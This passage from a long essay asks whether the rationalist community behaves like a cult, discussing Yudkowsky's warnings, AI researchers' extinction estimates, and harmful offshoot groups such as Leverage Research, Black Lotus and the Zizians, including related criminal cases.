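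Passing this test proves little, because a group can avoid everything on the list and still hurt people, for instance by making a member's job, home and friendships all depend on staying. Yudkowsky partly admits this when he mocks the person who reads that cults use sleep deprivation, notices that their own group doesn't, and sighs with relief.

"Both of my favorite Causes are at-risk for cultishness", Yudkowsky wrote, meaning powerful AI and rationality. With AI, the risk was that people might start to imagine a future system as a being that deserves every nice thing anyone says about it. With rationality, it was that giving people advice about how to think is "an inherently dangerous business". He called each danger a risk factor, not a disease.

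### Do the warnings work?

Yudkowsky worried that the essays might do the opposite of what he intended. He thought an evil guru would write an elaborate argument that the group was not a cult, and that nervous followers would be eager to accept it. Whenever Yudkowsky wrote about cultishness, he felt that he was reassuring people, even while telling them that the effort to resist it could never stop.

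LessWrong's early debates suggest that this was a real danger. People complained almost at once that the site looked like a cult. Within weeks of its launch in 2009, posts with titles such as *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info* and *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* were linking to the essay, and by March 2012 users were discussing the problem in a thread called "cult impressions". One user listed what a newcomer would notice: a doomsday belief, a gospel in the form of the Sequences, vigorous claims about quantum mechanics that nobody could test, and a charismatic leader who made his living from his followers. The user thought this would be enough for many people to see a cult, whatever finer distinctions members might draw. Others replied that outsiders would see the differences if they spent time on the site.

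Another user had spent two weekends at the house where Yudkowsky's institute housed visiting fellows. Residents expected one another to have read most of the Sequences, but they disagreed a lot and settled disagreements by argument. They criticized Yudkowsky too, though mostly on minor points. A whiteboard had notes comparing believers in the singularity with Marxists, with a warning that rationalists could dismiss any opponent as "irrational" just as Marxists had dismissed theirs as "counterrevolutionary". The visitor joked that at least everyone there had read the essays on cults, and concluded that the residents were resisting the pull towards cultishness. Someone replied that this made the residents more careful than any other small group the commenter knew of.

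That is good evidence of self-awareness, but two weekends are too short to find out what happens to someone who dissents on a major point. It is also the kind of comfort Yudkowsky was afraid of giving.

His own record is mixed. Less than three years after advising groups to tolerate dissent, he banned Roko's basilisk from LessWrong. If RationalWiki's editors are right that members learn their psychology from him, the Sequences did not fully succeed as an invitation to study science elsewhere. Brennan found that the Sequences also attract people who want an authority. But members do contradict him in public. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he has repeatedly held dramatic, confident beliefs about technology, and that the older ones turned out wrong.

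Some organizers have put the warnings into practice, as Arnold did with his precautions at the 2025 Solstice. His post *The Value (and Danger) of Ritual* had already linked to Yudkowsky's essays in December 2011. In July 2026 a reading group at Lighthaven, the community's venue in Berkeley, was still linking to *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*. But users had also linked to it in 2021, in threads about complaints against Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR. Familiarity with the essays had not prevented those complaints. Nobody knows how many others it did prevent, since finding out would require a comparison with similar groups that had never read them.

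A rule that puts money at stake may do more than an essay to counter this drift. In another post on Econlib, an economist describes a lunch group at George Mason University with the norm "bet or change your mind". Anyone who holds on to an opinion but won't bet on it loses standing, so the pressure to conform works against overconfidence. The economist thought this improved the group's thinking, though that is a member's impression. One of Yudkowsky's first readers asked whether groups that preach rationality are at least open to criticism by their own standard. Another replied that they can redefine "rationality" to exclude the critic's methods. Betting may address this problem, because a lost bet is harder to redefine.

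### Does the charge bear on whether AI is dangerous?

Yudkowsky wrote that cultishness is "a characteristic of groups more than hypotheses". New Age teachers talk a lot of nonsense about quantum physics, but that doesn't make the physics any less sound. He concluded that anyone interested in an idea should look at the idea and ignore its followers.

This is right whenever a person can check the argument. Whether a proof is valid or how an experiment turns out doesn't depend on whether the person checking is a fanatic or a sceptic. But the case that AI may kill everyone is long and partly technical, and most newcomers can't check all of it. They rely partly on the fact that many clever people have examined it and are worried, so it matters a great deal how those people came to agree.

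Suppose a newcomer gives a claim odds of 1 to 1,000. Ten witnesses have each looked into it separately, and each one's word is good enough to double the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the claim about as likely as not. If all ten are instead repeating what one person told them, the odds double only once, to 1 to 500. The newcomer hears ten sincere and intelligent people in both cases, and could mistake repetition for independent evidence. *A potential problem with group epistemics* uses a forecast about advanced AI to describe how people make this mistake when they treat one another's opinions as fresh evidence, though those opinions rest partly on evidence they already share.

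The picture becomes more distorted when people who disagree leave. If an argument has ten steps and each convinces 90 per cent of the people who reach it, only about 35 per cent accept the conclusion, and they are the ones who stay to discuss it. The case looks very secure to them because, whichever step a sceptic rejects, nine out of ten people who considered that step accepted it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or putting pressure on others.

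The charge can't show that AI is safe, but it can make the community's agreement weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. How much weaker depends on how many members reached their view independently of Yudkowsky. An outsider can't easily find that out, but a newcomer can ask for the views of people who depend less on the community.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

The newest large survey with a usable figure for extinction dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public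 Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on a separate question, 38 per cent put at least a 10 per cent chance on an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The survey is not fully independent of the community. Grace runs it from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey's connection with effective altruism. People who worry about AI might also be more likely to respond. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes checks for this bias, and Grace defends the method at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Being an expert at building AI systems also doesn't make someone good at predicting how those systems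 will affect the world.

The figures are old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". A newer survey, which Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. That is an opinion about policy and can't be converted into a probability of extinction. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. So Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months later, was far from alone in the industry. But many signatories work at companies that the community helped to shape,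 so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) shows that a large number of answers can be weak evidence. It reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question, but warns that their answers are not independent judgments, because the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts.

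People who choose to gather around the subject give much higher estimates than the researchers did. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a similar question about the period up to 2100, and their median estimate was 25 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at the Harvard event averaged 50.5 per cent before the discussion began. Better knowledge and the rapid progress of AI since 2023 could each explain part of the gap. But evaporative cooling and self-selection would also raise the estimates, and these figures are not enough to separate the causes.

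Someone who gave the community's opinion no weight would still have to consider the researchers' median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. The cult charge is stronger against Yudkowsky's much greater confidence, which few people outside his circle share. A newcomer should accept his view only after checking the arguments for it.

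## The groups that went wrong and what they show

Several small groups in or near the rationalist community have harmed their own members, and prosecutors link one of them to killings. The fullest study of these groups is an August 2025 article in Asterisk on rationalist cults by Ozy Brennan, who also wrote the reply to Torres. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups including Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, and spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community that have had very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm, and Brennan leaves those unnamed to protect their members' privacy.

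Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. They were probably franker than they would have been with a stranger, but they are not a random sample. A study of groups that went wrong also can't easily show what caused the problems, because healthy groups may have had the same features. Brennan partly makes up for this by including Benton House, a demanding group that did its members good.

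### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent organization that tried to build a complete theory of human psychology. Its researchers drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. They also practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. According to Brennan, belief reporting could do damage by itself. For example, someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

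When the theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers at Leverage tried bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later many of them took the occult literally, and even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. The group eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

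Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from her own sessions. Researchers lived together, dated one another, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. Each research group kept its work secret from the others, so the healthier groups couldn't act as a check on the rest.

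Zoe Curzi, a former member, described life in one of the worse groups in a public account in October 2021. She wrote that her group spent hours at a time trying to identify and expel demons that a rival group had supposedly planted in them, and that she had psychological symptoms that continued after she left. Another former member, Cathleen, answered that December with a long defence of the project, based on her much better experience. Both accounts may be accurate, since Brennan also found that some groups stayed normal to the end.

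### Black Lotus

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Brennan calls him an alleged rapist but doesn't mention any criminal case. The camp took much of its worldview from a role-playing game, *Mage: the Ascension*, which was supposed to help members see past social norms. Dill supposedly understood it best, which gave him a lot of control over the others.

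Former members told Brennan that Dill attributed every choice outsiders made to a hidden selfish motive, which for men was mostly sex. One of them thought this teaching had done more harm than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others for their opinion. If three said he was wrong and one said he was right, he sent his one supporter to talk to the objector. He also persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice to cure him was therefore worthwhile.

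These accounts fit Lifton's later definition of a cult, with its worshipped leader and exploited followers, much better than the accounts of Leverage do. But one member remembered Black Lotus with gratitude. He had a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and he learned that he could run a team of a dozen people.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Outsiders often describe LaSota as a cult leader. The people called Zizians don't use the name, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group. Most are vegan anarchists, and many are transgender. They believe that the two halves of a brain can have different values and genders, and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake. Trying to do this means losing sleep.

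LaSota fell out with MIRI and CFAR, accusing them of discriminating against trans women and misusing donors' money. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a CFAR event. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called the group a cult and gave it its name.

Investigators link the circle to six violent deaths, though two of the dead were associates of it. The cases stand as follows:

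- **Vallejo, California, November 2022.** Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old landlord in a dispute with the group over rent, said that several people stabbed him repeatedly and left a sword through his body. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that the attack had caused the shooting. The trial is due to start in January 2027.
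- **Pennsylvania, December 2022.** Someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home. Ramer, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported that a prosecutor had charged a member of the group, the couple's daughter, in June 2026. She faces two counts of first-degree murder.
- **Vallejo, 17 January 2025.** Someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a data scientist, and allege that he meant to silence a witness.
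- **Vermont, 20 January 2025.** David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group, died in a shootout after a traffic stop. Teresa Youngblut, who was driving, has pleaded not guilty to charges over Maland's death and could face execution if convicted.

Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the stop. Elder-Connors (2026), in *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, reports their argument that agents wanted to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" while knowing that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa. Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, quotes doubts raised in a filing about whether the officers' accounts are accurate. A hearing in September 2026 was the first in more than a year, and Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that the judge would now supervise the exchange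 of evidence. The judge set the next hearing for 23 November.

LaSota's federal case in Maryland is about possessing guns while a fugitive, not any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 a judge agreed to have her competency to stand trial evaluated. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would act as her own lawyer.

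### Benton House

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, aimed to recruit talented young rationalists. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community. He told Brennan that he would wake up tired and remind himself that "the lightcone", rationalist jargon for the future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned, and got his first programming job. He now works as a programmer and gives to charity, though he thinks nobody can keep up that intensity forever.

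Blume was vulnerable and believed that the stakes were enormous, yet the house helped him. Brennan found that the groups spent their days differently. Benton House residents remembered learning to drive, playing games about estimating probabilities and scrambling some thirty eggs in a wok. People from the harmful groups remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let one's comrades down. Even within Leverage, the groups with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better than those that spent their time on one another's minds. People writing a program can test whether it runs, but they may never settle a theory about a housemate's hidden motives by discussing it.

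The harmful groups also tended to isolate their members, sometimes by accident. Members of Leverage had to defend their employer whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them. Many recruits were mentally ill, traumatized or barely able to pay for a room, and some transgender members had lost their families. A person with nowhere else to live is easier to mistreat and finds it harder to leave. Some people also believed that AI was about to kill everyone and that their own depression or procrastination was keeping them from helping, so they put up with almost anything that promised to fix them.

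Brennan gives seven pieces of advice to people worried about joining a harmful group:

- Be wary if you and the group mostly discuss psychology and social dynamics, especially if the conversations are tense, last for hours and concern members' feelings about one another.
- Do things that have some external measure of success, and test your beliefs against reality.
- Keep more than one social circle, ideally with several friends who aren't rationalists.
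- Keep your work, your housing and your therapy separate.
- Before you believe something because everyone around you does, check the argument or ask an outsider whom you didn't meet through the group.
- The longer and more abstract an argument is, the less you should trust it, above all if it concludes that you may hurt people or that only one thing matters.
- Think hard before joining a high-demand group if you have nowhere else to go.

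Nobody has tested whether this advice works. Most of it is easy to follow, but the people who most need the last item find it the hardest.

### Complaints about the centre of the community

A defender of the community can disown the Zizians more easily than they can disown MIRI or CFAR. Days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote that most of what had disturbed people about Leverage had also happened around those two institutions. She described secrecy about research, a pervasive fear that AI would soon destroy the world, and her own psychotic episode in 2017, which put her in hospital.

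Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the influence of a smaller circle within the community, which Alexander linked to several breakdowns. A man he had named disagreed, and Alexander added a note saying so. Psychotic illness often begins in early adulthood, so a community with thousands of young adults would have some cases whatever it did. But several cases among people who knew one another deserve more explanation, and neither Taylor's account nor Alexander's reply can establish the cause.

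In March 2023 Bloomberg reported allegations by women of sexual harassment and abuse in the Bay Area community. The allegations concern individuals and don't establish whether misconduct is more common there than in other social scenes or workplaces. But the community's way of life makes complaining riskier, because a woman's employer, landlord and friends may all know the man she accuses. She has more to lose than a woman who can complain at work and then go home to people who have never met him.

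### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They also allege that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters with everyone inside and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him.

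Yudkowsky condemned the attack, which had prompted Andreessen's "apocalypse cult" remark. In ABC7 San Francisco's account of the case, prosecutors cite Moreno-Gama's writings against AI companies but not membership of any rationalist group. Without evidence that a group recruited or encouraged him, the attack does little to support Andreessen's charge. It better fits Torres's warning about extreme means, because an unstable reader can come across a frightening idea without ever meeting anyone from the community. A group's precautions for its members will not protect such a reader.

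### Beliefs or group pressure?

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the groups' beliefs were the core reason for the harm. Many academics regard beliefs as secondary. They think threats, lack of sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader control members, and the doctrine provides excuses. Yudkowsky's account is closer to the academics', since he thought any group with a cause tends to become cultish.

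The Zizians are the best evidence for the power of beliefs. They had argued for years, seriously and coherently, for a version of decision theory on which a person should always escalate when threatened, because nobody gains by threatening someone who is certain to fight back whatever the cost. This reasoning depends on other people knowing about the commitment in advance, and a border agent at a traffic stop can't know about it. Brennan is sure that this theory led to the violence, and points out that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. LaSota therefore probably didn't influence Snyder through methods such as sleep deprivation.

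That evidence is weaker than it looks. Brennan concedes that any account of the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. Snyder may have known LaSota only through her writing, but a marriage licence links him to Youngblut, so he was not simply a solitary reader. Prosecutors allege that the motive was to silence a witness, which is also a common motive in killings that have nothing to do with decision theory. From jail, Snyder dictated a letter to Yudkowsky saying that he had once been a follower but no longer was. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

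Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed an explanation in 2023 based mainly on the ordinary desire to fit in. A group forms around a demanding standard, such as doing as much good as possible, and members earn respect by living up to it. Insecure members try to outdo one another. Those who won't keep up leave, which is evaporative cooling again, and the standard rises for those who stay. Each person is guessing what the others will approve of, so the group can end up doing things few members would defend on reflection. Habryka gave this account at most about a 50 per cent chance of explaining the cases he had in mind.

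His explanation still leaves a role for beliefs. Group pressure may determine how extreme members become, while their beliefs determine what they do as a result. Monks who compete in devotion may end up meditating all day and harm only themselves. People who compete to do the most to change the world have more dangerous ways to win, including fraud and terrorism.

This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Thousands of people have read the same essays on decision theory and AI without hurting anyone, so the community's shared beliefs can't be enough to cause the harm. Leverage's research groups started from the same ideas about the mind but turned out very differently, partly because of what their members did all day. But the beliefs did contribute to the harm. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", or acting on all the implications of one's beliefs, which makes a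 bad idea more dangerous. They are also quick to distrust experts, and people who do so may find a different authority. As Taylor told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

### Are such groups unusually common?

If the ACX survey's roughly 6,000 respondents stand in for the community, Brennan's half dozen groups amount to about one for every thousand members. Some of those groups did no apparent harm, and counting only the three that Brennan names as harmful gives one for every two thousand. The rate could be several times higher if the community consists only of those who live and work mainly among other rationalists. The groups also appeared over many years, during which thousands of people came and went.

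Counting deaths doesn't help much either. Prosecutors link people around the Zizians to four killings, those of Lind, Maland and the Zajkos. The United States has roughly five homicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a population of 6,000 would have about five in the 16 years from LessWrong's launch to 2025. But rationalists are better educated than the average American, so one would expect fewer. All four killings are also connected with one small circle, and a single cluster isn't enough to estimate a rate.

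Effective altruism may be the closest comparison, because it attracts similar people with similar ideas. In the discussion of Habryka's explanation, one commenter argued that far more of these incidents had happened among rationalists than among effective altruists, and more in the Bay Area than elsewhere. Habryka disagreed because he thought the most important case by far was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted its founder, a prominent effective altruist, of fraud. FTX had little to do with the rationalists and was not based in the Bay Area. The commenter was comparing the number of incidents, while Habryka was considering their importance. The movements also overlap so much that people couldn't agree which one early Leverage belonged to.

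The Bay Area's personal-growth scene would be another candidate. Brennan mentions the Esalen Institute (a retreat centre) and Circling (a practice in which people discuss how they feel about one another) as examples of the same fascination with the mind. Nobody seems to have counted how many harmful groups that scene has produced, or how many people have passed through it. If Campbell's account of the cultic milieu is right, small groups should keep forming there too.

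No one has fairly compared how often rationalists and other subcultures produce harmful groups. That would require a single definition of a harmful group and an equally thorough search of several subcultures of known size. Rationalists write very long public accounts of their own failures, and journalists are drawn to murders with a philosophical motive, so harmful rationalist groups are easier to find than most. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. That could be true, but the evidence can't establish it, or that rationalists are unusually prone to forming cults.
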